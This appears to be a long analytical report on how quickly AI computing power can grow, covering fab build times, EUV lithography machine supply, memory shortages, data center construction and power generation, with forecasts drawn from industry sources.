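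GATE's default settings are less favorable. For hardware research, *c* is 0.14 and *b* is about 0.077, so *r* is about 1.8. For AI researchers to keep *r* above 1, mental work would then have to make up more than 55% of research input, compared with 20% if the historical figure of 5 is right. That share would be hard to reach in manufacturing research, though perhaps not in chip design.

The equation holds the research budget fixed, but a more productive economy could afford to spend more on research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) finds that this economic feedback can help offset diminishing returns. If the budget grew, research effort would rise faster than chip performance, and progress could accelerate even with an *r* somewhat below 1.

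A 65% chance seems reasonable, given how far the historical estimates are above 1 and how much of the research depends on experiments. But this is the chance that doublings get shorter at all, and they could shorten very slowly. With GATE's settings, even if AI could supply every part of the research input, each doubling would take 96% as long as the last. Chips would have to double in performance about 16 times, a roughly 60,000-fold improvement, before the doubling time fell by half. With an *r* of 5 and no duplicated effort, the doubling time would fall by almost half after a single doubling.

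## How long does a leading-edge chip factory take to build, and could automation shorten it?

A leading-edge fab takes roughly three to five years from the start of construction to full output. AI and robots could perhaps cut that to two or three years, but each test wafer would still take months to go through the finished fab's production line. Even if each fab is slow to build, total chip output can grow quickly if chipmakers build many fabs at once and their suppliers can equip them all.

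### From empty site to finished building

Wei's estimate of two to three years for construction matches past experience in the US. Epoch AI finds that US fabs took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, and warns that permits and other preparation could add years before construction starts.

Crews prepare the site, pour the foundations, put up the shell and fit the cleanroom inside it. The cleanroom needs almost dust-free air because a single particle can ruin a circuit. Robots could save the most time at this stage. A site where crews work 56 hours a week is idle two-thirds of the time, so robot crews working around the clock could in principle finish three times as fast. The gain would be smaller at sites that already run extra shifts. Other factories could also prefabricate wall panels and pipework while the foundations set, and AI planning could reduce the time crews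 spend waiting for each other. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, but that is a small part of a two-year build, and crews can often work elsewhere on the site in the meantime.

A finished fab building can still be more than a year from making chips. In April 2026 TSMC described construction of its second Arizona fab as complete, with volume production to begin in the second half of 2027. Equipment will not start moving in until the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). If part of that gap is a wait for equipment, faster construction would not have made the first chips arrive sooner.

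### Tools and yield

Epoch AI estimates that chipmaking tools take 12 to 18 months to arrive, so a chipmaker has to order them long before the building is ready. Technicians then connect and calibrate hundreds or thousands of machines. Robots could do much of this around the clock. Burn-in tests are harder to shorten, because some faults appear only after a machine has run for weeks or months.

Once the tools work, engineers run test wafers to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a small change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. Some defects appear only when the fab is running a thousand wafers a day. An engineer who develops AI for one of Samsung's US fabs argues that nobody can simulate these effects well enough to do without real wafers. AI might find the cause of a defect in minutes, but testing the fix could still take months.

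Chipmakers can reduce this wait by trying many fixes at once on different wafers. They can also start this work before the fab exists. By July 2026, TSMC had a yield of nearly 90% on a memory circuit it uses to test its A14 process, well over a year before planned volume production.

Copying a mature process into a new fab should also require less learning. TSMC keeps its newest process in Taiwan, close to its researchers, and its second Arizona fab will use a 3-nanometer process that has been in production since late 2022. An AI-driven expansion could copy mature processes too, but its chips would be a generation or two behind.

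Higher yields would also get more chips from existing fabs. *Terafab*, by former ASML engineer fernandovd, assumes a 70% yield for the dies in Nvidia's B200 chip. Raising that to 100% would give 43% more working dies from the same wafers, but a fab can make that gain only once.

### How much time could automation save?

The table below gives a rough idea of the possible savings for a fab that takes four years today.

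| Stage | Months today | Months with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Building and cleanroom | 24 | 13 |
| Installing and testing tools | 8 | 5 |
| Raising yield and output | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 48 | 27 |

The second column assumes that robots triple the speed of two-thirds of the construction work and double the speed of three-quarters of the installation work. It also assumes that engineers now need four rounds of tests to improve yield, each with three months to process the wafers and one month to analyze the results, and that AI would make the analysis almost instant and learn enough from each round to need three rounds instead of four.

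Even under these generous assumptions, the fab takes more than two years. If construction and installation took no time, running test wafers would still take nine months. Under the original assumptions, the building would be ready after 13 months, but tools ordered on the first day might not have arrived by then. Building any faster would save little time unless toolmakers sped up too.

### A fab engineer's estimate

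The industry association SEMI projects that capacity for advanced chips (7 nanometers and below) will grow 14% a year. Starting from that projection, the Samsung engineer estimates that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, growth would rise to only about 17–18% a year over the next two to three years. After three years at those rates, the industry would have about a tenth more capacity than without the AI.

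The engineer's main reasons are that toolmakers cannot expand quickly and that raising yield requires processing real wafers. The engineer thinks even capable humanoid robots would add little, because advanced fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repairs, and new technicians can learn entry-level work in 8 to 10 weeks. The engineer is 70–80% confident in this account of the bottlenecks but calls the size of the speedup a guess.

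The estimate is low partly because it covers only three years. A fab that AI started planning today would not reach full volume in that time, so AI could mostly get more out of existing fabs and speed up those already under way. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to growth over five or ten years. The argument about robots is also about running fabs, but robots might help more by building fabs and the factories that make chipmaking tools.

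The estimate also doesn't account for much higher spending. Growth of 14% a year depends partly on how much chipmakers are willing to invest. When TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real, Tom's Hardware reported. By July TSMC had raised the budget to $60–64 billion, about 50% more than the $40–41 billion that SemiWiki, a chip industry site, gives for 2025.

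If new capacity rose in proportion to spending, an increase of that size would lift growth from 14% to 21% a year, without any help from AI. The real effect would take years to arrive and would be smaller, because newer processes cost more per wafer. But AI that could do all office work would make chips far more valuable and give chipmakers much less reason to be cautious. The engineer's figure is a plausible guess for the first few years at roughly today's level of investment, but not for what an all-out effort could achieve.

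### Longer waits for larger investments

How long an AI company waits for more computing power depends on what someone has to build to provide it. Epoch AI estimates these lead times, counted from planning to use:

| Computing investment | What it requires | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 |
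| $10–30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | A major fab upgrade | 2 |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 |

Over the whole range, lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI expects this to slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They would rather increase spending tenfold, see whether the resulting AI makes money, and then decide whether to continue. They wait longer for that evidence as the investments get larger.

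Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which it says has over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. The longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

One year per tenfold increase is a rough average, and Epoch AI also considers figures of four and eight months. Companies can sometimes build much faster than usual. For example, xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. The five-year delay also depends on investors waiting for the results of one expansion before they pay for the next.

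TSMC is building several Arizona fabs at once. It broke ground on its fifth on December 4, 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), before the second had made any chips in volume. Chen reports that the third should start receiving tools in September 2027 and that the fourth was already in site preparation in July.

### Building many fabs at once

Build time delays growth in chipmaking capacity but doesn't cap it. Suppose the industry has 20 fabs and each new one takes four years to build. If chipmakers start 20 more today, capacity doubles in four years, an average of 19% a year. If they start 60, it quadruples, an average of 41% a year. Neither case requires building any fab faster, but chipmakers have to commit the money years before they sell the chips.

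TSMC is already doing some of this. As of July, it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over several years and planned at least four more in Arizona beyond those already announced. It is starting 2-nanometer production at five fab phases (sections of a fab that open separately) in the first year, according to Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*. Capacity for that process and its successor, A16, should grow 70% a year through 2028. That is much faster than 14%, but new processes start from a small base. TSMC can also convert older lines. For example, it is converting 5-nanometer tools to make 3-nanometer chips, which increases 3-nanometer capacity but reduces 5-nanometer capacity.

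Building in parallel works if suppliers can expand while the fabs are under construction. TSMC tells toolmakers its plans well in advance, and in July it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. Suppliers would have much less warning of a sudden AI-driven surge.

If all new fabs depend on one supplier that cannot expand in time, starting more of them only adds buildings without equipment. Advanced fabs all need EUV lithography machines, and fernandovd points out that doubling production of these machines would require a few specialized companies to double their output of mirrors, lasers and other parts. Memory and packaging could also be bottlenecks.

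Robots might do more to increase the number of fabs being built at once than to speed up each one. Sixty sites need about sixty times as many workers as one, and those workers are hard to find if all the projects start together. Robots could also staff new factories for toolmakers and their suppliers, but the robots would have to be built first.

### Terafab

Musk's Terafab plan combines an unusually fast schedule with enormous scale. SpaceX and Tesla want to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, with logic, memory and packaging at one site. Construction began at Tesla's Austin campus in April 2026 (EconoTimes, *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*, 2026). The companies plan to build the main complex in Grimes County, Texas, with 100 million square feet of space, more than five times that of the world's largest building (Hong, *Everything’s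 bigger in Texas*, 2026). The first phase will cost at least $16.8 billion, roughly the price of one leading-edge fab.

In October, Musk said Terafab aimed to have a working test chip in May or June 2027 and to reach volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the dates very aggressive and put "big error bars" on them (Cherney, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*). On that schedule, volume production would start little more than two years after the Grimes County plan was announced in August 2026. That is at the fast end of TSMC's range for construction alone, and Terafab is a new organization that has never made chips in volume. Intel has joined the project and could save it years of process development, but the companies have not explained how they will work together.

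Musk says ASML and other suppliers have sped up their deliveries (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*), but he did not directly answer when an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines. If suppliers simply move Terafab ahead of other customers, its fab will open sooner but the world's chip capacity won't grow faster. Terafab would add to that capacity only if its orders led suppliers to make more tools.

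Terafab's longer-term goal would require many more tools. It has informally told equipment makers that it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, including more than 300,000 for logic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. That is at least 3.6 million logic wafers a year, about equal to fernandovd's estimate of TSMC's annual leading-edge capacity at the end of 2025.

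Even this would fall far short of a terawatt a year with today's chips. By fernandovd's estimate, reaching a terawatt would take 24–28 million wafers a year for the main AI chips alone, about seven times as many. Printing them would occupy roughly 250 EUV machines full time, and chipmakers had only about 330 in production use worldwide at the end of 2025.

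## Do lithography machines and other equipment cap the growth of computing power?

From about 2028, lithography machines will probably limit how many leading-edge chips the world can make. That would slow the growth of computing power but not stop it. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, plans to raise its output by 30% in 2027 and wants to raise it further in 2028. Even if the number of machines grew by only 14% a year, computing power could grow several times as fast, because both the machines and the chips keep improving. For now, memory seems to be the tighter limit.

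### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine prints the mask's pattern in a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The fab then etches the pattern into the wafer or fills it with material, and repeats the process for the next layer. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a 3-nanometer wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, and that the 20 or so with the finest patterns need EUV.

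Shorter wavelengths can print finer details. The best of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, compared with 13.5 for EUV. To make EUV light, the machine fires laser pulses that turn tiny droplets of molten tin into glowing plasma, tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine keeps it in a vacuum and directs it with mirrors instead of lenses. The mask and the wafer move quickly in opposite directions during each exposure, and successive layers have to line up to within about three nanometers.

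ASML had EUV working in some form by the early 2010s, but needed another five to seven years to make it reliable enough for mass production. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up on EUV. A newcomer would have to repeat ASML's work and find someone to make the parts, many of which have only one supplier.

A subsidiary of the German company Zeiss, 24.9% owned by ASML, makes the mirrors. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers. Cymer, which ASML owns, builds the light source in San Diego, and the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut. Patel thinks each machine has about 18 mirrors, so Zeiss would have to make roughly 1,200 a year for ASML's current output. Workers coat each mirror with many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in the coating or curvature can ruin it. ASML then assembles and tests the machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it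 back together. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine with installation.

### ASML's expansion plans

In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase this by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. By October it had told investors that planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 and that it was investigating a larger increase for 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers have already asked about orders for 2030. Most customers expect shortages in the industry to last until at least 2028, 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026) reports.

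ASML expects its revenue from EUV machines to grow more than 45% in 2026, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). At constant prices, that would imply that it shipped about 45 machines in 2025. Prices have been rising, so the real number was probably a little higher.

The table below starts from fernandovd's estimate of 330 machines in production use at the end of 2025. It assumes that ASML achieves the second 30% increase, that its output then stays flat, and that chipmakers retire no machines.

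| Year | New machines | Machines at year's end | Growth of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 395 | 20% |
| 2027 | 85 | 480 | 22% |
| 2028 | 110 | 590 | 23% |
| 2029 | 110 | 700 | 19% |
| 2030 | 110 | 810 | 16% |

If ASML instead kept raising its output by 30% a year, the fleet's annual growth would also approach 30%, and the fleet would double about every 2.6 years.

### Patel's ceiling for 2030

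Patel expects the number of EUV machines to be the limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029. He argues that most other bottlenecks are easier to clear. Amazon has built data centers in eight months, and packaging is much simpler than making chips.

He starts from the wafers needed for one gigawatt of data center capacity using Nvidia's Rubin chips: about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 of memory. At 20 EUV exposures each, the 3-nanometer wafers need 1.1 million passes through a machine. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year:

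$$75 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.9 \approx 590{,}000$$

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of chips made per year. He estimates that chipmakers will have about 700 machines by the end of 2030. If all those machines made only AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

That ceiling is high. Patel expects the US to add about 20 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add about 52 gigawatts a year by 2030. Growing beyond the ceiling would be hard. With 700 machines in use and 100 new ones a year, the fleet grows 14% a year. To double the fleet in a single year, ASML would have to make 700 machines instead of 100.

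In this forecast, Patel assumed ASML would produce about 80 machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, but under its current plans ASML could reach 110 in 2028.

The number of machines needed per gigawatt is also quite uncertain. Making a terawatt of chips a year, which is Terafab's goal, would take 3,500 machines at Patel's rate, but fernandovd estimated about 250. Fernandovd counted only the main AI chips and assumed about half as many wafers per gigawatt. If each wafer needs 20 passes, fernandovd's figure also implies that machines work more than three times as fast as Patel assumes.

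Patel's slower speed fits better with the number of machines chipmakers have bought, although ASML rates its latest standard machine at about 220 wafers an hour, which is close to the faster speed. TSMC's leading-edge capacity of about 3.6 million wafers a year would require 72 million passes at 20 per wafer. At the faster speed, 36 machines would be enough, and it would be hard to explain why the industry has 330. TSMC would need about 120 at Patel's speed. The limit on a terawatt is therefore probably much closer to Patel's estimate than to fernandovd's.

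### Why computing power can grow faster than the fleet

Patel keeps his calculation simple by leaving out improvements to the machines. New machines are much faster than the first ones, and ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. Service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, and Evertiq reports strong demand for upgrades that raise productivity.

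Chips are also improving. OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025 implies that its computing power per watt rose by about a third each year. If a gigawatt of chips keeps needing the same number of EUV passes, computing power per pass rises at the same rate. Finally, AI chips can be made on wafers that would otherwise go to phones and other products.

These gains multiply. The table below uses a 14% growth rate for the fleet and illustrative guesses for the speed of the machines and AI's share of their time.

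| Source of growth | Increase per year |
|---|---|
| More machines | 14% |
| Faster machines | 5% |
| More computing power per pass | 33% |
| AI's share rising from 25% to 50% over four years | 19% |
| All four combined | 89% |

At 89% a year, the computing power of newly made AI chips would double about every 13 months. AI's share can't rise forever, and once it stopped rising, growth would fall to 59% a year, or a doubling about every 18 months. Sales of AI computing power currently double every nine months, so an EUV shortage would noticeably slow growth but come nowhere near stopping it.

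The 33% rate of improvement is probably the weakest assumption. Part of the past improvement came from using less precise numbers in calculations, and developers can't keep reducing precision indefinitely. Finer chip processes may also need more EUV passes per wafer. But progress could be faster than 33% if AI is doing the chip research.

### Could ASML expand much faster?

Money is not the main obstacle. Patel estimates that the three and a half lithography machines needed to add a gigawatt of computing capacity a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion. AI companies could pay several times the current price for the machines with little effect on the total cost.

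Patel blames both slow supply chains and a lack of ambition. Chip suppliers have been through many booms and busts, and he says neither ASML nor Zeiss has tried to expand massively. If he is right, their past growth is a poor guide to how fast they could grow with guaranteed orders. Webull reports that ASML was focusing on its existing sites and did not need new clean rooms to meet demand. New buildings could presumably add much more capacity, but only after several years.

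Skilled labor is harder to buy. The people who make the mirrors and align the stages are few and highly specialized, and ASML says its supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies, according to Patel. AI could help train workers, find defects and design parts that are easier to make, and robots might eventually do the assembly. But one slow supplier can delay the machine, so AI would have to speed up nearly all the suppliers.

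The Samsung engineer would change their mind about slow growth if AI helped ASML raise its output from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's plan gets a little over halfway to 200 in that time. Tripling output in two years requires growth of about 73% a year, which looks very hard without AI, but maybe not impossible with AI and an all-out effort.

### Printing more chips without more EUV machines

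Chipmakers can also print fine patterns with DUV machines by splitting each pattern into several coarser ones and exposing them in turn. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a risk of misaligned layers, which lowers the yield. Chinese fabs already make 7-nanometer chips this way.

Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI companies could do the same if EUV ran short. Performance on the same type of calculation only roughly tripled between Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, and its B100, and some of that gain came from better design. A new 7-nanometer chip with a modern design might therefore not be so bad.

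Dylan Patel replied that raw calculating speed understates the difference. Large AI models run across many chips, and moving data between chips is far slower than moving it within one. When running some large models at a speed users would want, Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips, although their raw speeds differ by a factor of only two or three.

But this example partly supports the other side. The gap between Hopper and Blackwell comes largely from networking and other design choices, some of which would work on 7-nanometer chips too. Better lithography cannot explain it because, as Dylan Patel points out, both come from the same generation of manufacturing process. He accepts that companies might turn to older processes if they get desperate enough, despite the higher cost and power use. They would also need more DUV machines. ASML plans to raise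 output of its most advanced DUV type from about 130 machines in 2026 to about 170 in 2027, the same 30% increase as for EUV.

ASML's next generation of machines, high-NA EUV, uses larger optics to print finer details and can replace several standard exposures with one. ASML (2025) reported that customers had run more than 300,000 wafers on these machines. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML remains cautious about 2026*, by September 2026 ASML expected them to be ready for production by the end of the year, and Samsung planned to use them for memory in 2028. High-NA machines need even larger Zeiss mirrors, so they don't solve the supplier problem.

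Brighter light would let each machine work faster. Patel says ASML's suppliers are working on raising the source's power from 500 watts to 1,000, which could halve the exposure time. If exposure takes half the time a wafer spends in the machine, that would raise output by a third. Startups such as xLight want to make EUV light with particle accelerators instead of tin. This could replace the source, but the machine would still need the mirrors and stages. A completely new kind of lithography could avoid those too, though EUV's history suggests that getting from a working prototype to mass production would take many years.

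China is trying to build its own EUV machines because export controls prevent it from buying ASML's. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to be making many of them. He thinks China will be able to build DUV machines entirely from domestic parts by then, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number a shot in the dark. Chinese machines could add a lot to world supply in the 2030s, but they probably won't come soon enough to remove a shortage in 2028.

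### Memory and packaging

Memory is already a serious bottleneck. Each bit of HBM takes up as much wafer area as three or four bits of ordinary memory that could have gone into phones and computers. In March 2026, Patel said that memory prices had tripled and that memory accounted for about 30% of the investment Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for the year. He expected smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027, partly because makers of cheap phones can't absorb the cost.

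AI companies could use ordinary memory instead of HBM, but their chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. One HBM stack in a Rubin chip transfers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory attached along the same length of the chip's edge transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less. That might be enough for an AI agent that can work slowly in the background, but Patel doubts there is much demand for slow agents, because the most valuable work tends to be urgent. AI research during a takeoff would also be urgent, because slower researchers would slow the feedback loop.

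Memory makers are responding to the shortage by buying more machines. ASML expects its sales of machines for memory to grow 75% in 2026, compared with 25% for advanced logic. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) links the growth in memory sales to the tight supply and high prices of both ordinary memory and HBM. New memory fabs take years to open, so the shortage will ease slowly.

Making memory also takes EUV capacity. In Patel's calculation, 3-nanometer logic accounts for 1.1 million of the 2 million EUV passes per gigawatt. The few 5-nanometer wafers account for only a small part of the rest, so memory must need about 40% of the total. If memory makers buy more EUV machines to catch up, fewer will be left for logic, and the memory shortage will become an EUV shortage.

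Advanced packaging was still limiting TSMC's customers in July 2026, but it should be easier to expand than logic or memory production because it doesn't need EUV. Logic wafers are also scarce, but the tripling of memory prices suggests that memory is the tightest limit at the moment. Prices are an imperfect comparison, though, because TSMC tends to raise its prices less than memory makers do in a shortage.

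Fabs also need machines to deposit, etch and inspect each layer. These are less likely than EUV machines to set a long-term limit, because several companies compete to make most of them.

### Would leading-edge chips hold back the whole economy?

Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year using today's production methods. A commenter on this analysis argued that doubling leading-edge chip production might be the hardest part of doubling the economy's physical capital, and that doing so every year with current technology could be tricky. The commenter still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely.

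Binder replied that chips, even if expensive, are too small a share of the necessary capital to be the bottleneck, and that building more fabs at once can compensate for long build times. Binder was also describing an economy already arranged for fast growth, not the transition from today's economy, in which some industries start out much too small.

The commenter was not convinced that spending could overcome such complexity and long delays, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder agreed that the analysis could have missed a chip bottleneck within a broader industry category. Someone else pointed out that EUV might be hard to scale but less advanced chips might not be.

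We can estimate when the limit would arrive from Binder's own assumptions that one server with eight AI chips can do the work of about 130 people and uses about 12 kilowatts. Replacing all of the roughly 165 million workers in the US would then take about 15 gigawatts of servers, less than the US is adding in 2026. If the number of servers doubled along with the economy, the first doubling would add 15 gigawatts, the fourth 120 and the fifth 240. Patel's ceiling for 2030 is 200 gigawatts a year, so if the economy doubled every year, the fifth doubling would exceed it, which is very close to the commenter's guess.

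The result depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. Binder bases this figure on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If AI needed ten times as much as Binder assumes, the second doubling would already require 300 gigawatts of new chips. If it needed a thousand times as much, Binder accepts that chips could slow growth considerably, but expects the slowdown to be temporary because the cost of running AI would fall quickly.

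## How fast can data centers and their power supply be built?

A large AI data center usually takes one to two years to build, and the fastest have taken a few months. Its power supply can take much longer if the developer waits for a grid connection or a new gas turbine, so many developers now plan to generate electricity on site. At the end of 2026, chips still limit AI more than power does. Power would become a bigger problem if chip production grew several-fold, because turbine makers have sold most of their output for years ahead.

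### Present scale and spending

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. In September, when Epoch AI tracked 86 sites, it estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI computing power. If the share is similar now, AI data centers worldwide can draw roughly 45 gigawatts. That is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts.

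The largest site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.246 gigawatts of computing equipment. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2.263 gigawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, but Stewart and Cottier (2026) projected in *OpenAI Stargate* that it would have more than 9 gigawatts by 2029.

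Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. By October, their plans for 2026 totaled as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). In June, Epoch AI expected investment by these four companies and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then need to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings to keep expanding.

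### How fast the quickest sites went up

The 122-day record for xAI's first Colossus is a little misleading, because the company put the chips in an empty factory instead of constructing a building. Colossus 2 is a better guide to what is possible at large scale. It had no computing capacity at the end of February 2025. By mid-October it had the equivalent of 280,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and it now has almost 1.5 million.

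Construction at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, began in 2024, and the first chips were running by late September 2025. The site now has 824 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 1.15 gigawatts with typical overheads. That is close to the 1.2 gigawatts that the developer, Crusoe, wanted to reach in 2026.

Other sites have fallen behind. The table compares Epoch AI's projections from around June 2026 with its estimates from late November, in millions of H100 equivalents.

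| Site | Projection | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 by July | 1.48 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 by November | 1.02 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 0.82 by late June | 0.82 |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 by October | 0.77 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 by mid-November | Under 0.77 |

Revised estimates could explain part of the difference, but two of the five sites appear to be late. Meta's Hyperion, a very large project, has however sped up. In 2025 Epoch AI expected it to take until late 2029 or 2030, but now expects completion in 2028.

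### From land to cooling

A developer first needs land, preferably near a high-voltage line and a gas pipeline. An existing site saves time. Meta started Prometheus in 2017 as an ordinary data center and converted it for AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

The local utility then studies whether its network can carry the extra load. If it can't, the network needs new lines or substations. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, far longer than the data center itself takes. Utilities also have to sort the serious requests in the queue from those for what GlobeSt describes as "phantom data centers", whose developers ask for power without firm plans to build.

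The grid also needs enough power plants. Large US plants have historically taken two to six years to build, though Epoch AI expects AI projects to be near the low end.

Large transformers reduce the voltage of the incoming power. Switchgear, a set of heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers, distributes the power and cuts off faults. Manufacturers of this equipment are expanding, but slowly. Prolec GE, a transformer maker that GE Vernova agreed to buy in 2025, has put about $300 million into its US and Mexican factories. Its investment peaks in 2026 to support sales in 2028, according to Statementdog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Siemens Energy is spending €220 million on its transformer factory in Nuremberg. Parts can also be scarce. In October 2026 GE Vernova (2026) agreed to buy Trench Group, which makes bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current into a transformer's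 tank.

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so the cooling system has to grow along with the computers. Crews install it along with the racks and networking. Epoch AI assumes that a building takes about 150 days to start operating after its roof is finished, and longer if the cooling or power equipment arrives late.

### Gas turbines

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova is aiming for output of about 20 gigawatts a year. Siemens Energy will deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts this year, and Mitsubishi plans to double its 2024 capacity (Jaffe 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). If Mitsubishi now makes about 10 gigawatts a year, which is a guess, the three together would make about 45 gigawatts a year.

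Their backlogs are about five times that. GE Vernova's orders and reservations reached 122 gigawatts by the end of September 2026, and it expects at least 130 by the end of the year. Jaffe gives a backlog of 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi's large turbines. Siemens Energy quotes a wait of about three years, shorter than GE Vernova's.

Most of the wait is due to backlog. GE Vernova can deliver wind turbines in about nine months, though they are different machines. In November 2026 it took an order for three in Germany, with delivery starting in August 2027.

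The backlog may also overstate how many power plants are coming. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said at a conference in March that customers often reserve a turbine with a deposit of 20–25% before they have hired anyone to build the plant (GE Vernova, 2026). If some of those projects fail, others will move up the queue.

### Getting power without waiting for the grid

Developers can generate power on site, and the largest new proposals would do without the grid entirely, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Dylan Patel argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026) that there are enough options to keep power from becoming the main limit.

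Turbines derived from jet engines are smaller than standard power-plant turbines and quicker to install, but cost more per gigawatt. GE Vernova is also making more of an older 90-megawatt model in Belfort, France. This model burns more fuel than newer ones, but the company told investors it can add 2 gigawatts of output a year without investing in the factory (GE Vernova, 2025). Piston engines, including ship engines, come from different factories, so buyers don't have to wait for turbines, but it takes many of them to supply a gigawatt. Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, usually at a higher price. All of these need a gas supply and spare units in case some break down.

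Solar power with batteries needs no fuel, but it takes a lot of equipment. If panels produce a quarter of their rated power on average, supplying a constant gigawatt takes 4 gigawatts of panels, plus roughly 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through the night. At $1 a watt for installed panels and $200 a kilowatt-hour for batteries, that costs about $7 billion, and the system still needs backup power for cloudy weeks.

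A site can also connect to the grid sooner by agreeing to cut its demand at peak times, because grids need their full capacity for only a small part of the year. A one-gigawatt data center that shut down for 88 hours a year would lose 1% of its computing time. Patel puts the yearly price of a gigawatt of computing at $10–13 billion, so the loss would be $100–130 million a year.

The same price shows why companies will pay so much for speed. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of power for a year costs about $440 million. Doubling the electricity price would add only about 4% to the cost of computing. Over five years, that comes to about $2.2 billion, less than the value of opening the data center three months earlier.

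Cheap electricity is therefore also a weak reason to put data centers in orbit, where solar panels can get nearly constant sunlight, since even free power would save only about 4%. Patel is skeptical because AI chips often fail and would be hard to repair in space, preparing them for launch delays their use, and they would come from the same overstretched fabs. The first projects are tiny. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100, and Google said it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

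### Adding 100 gigawatts in a year

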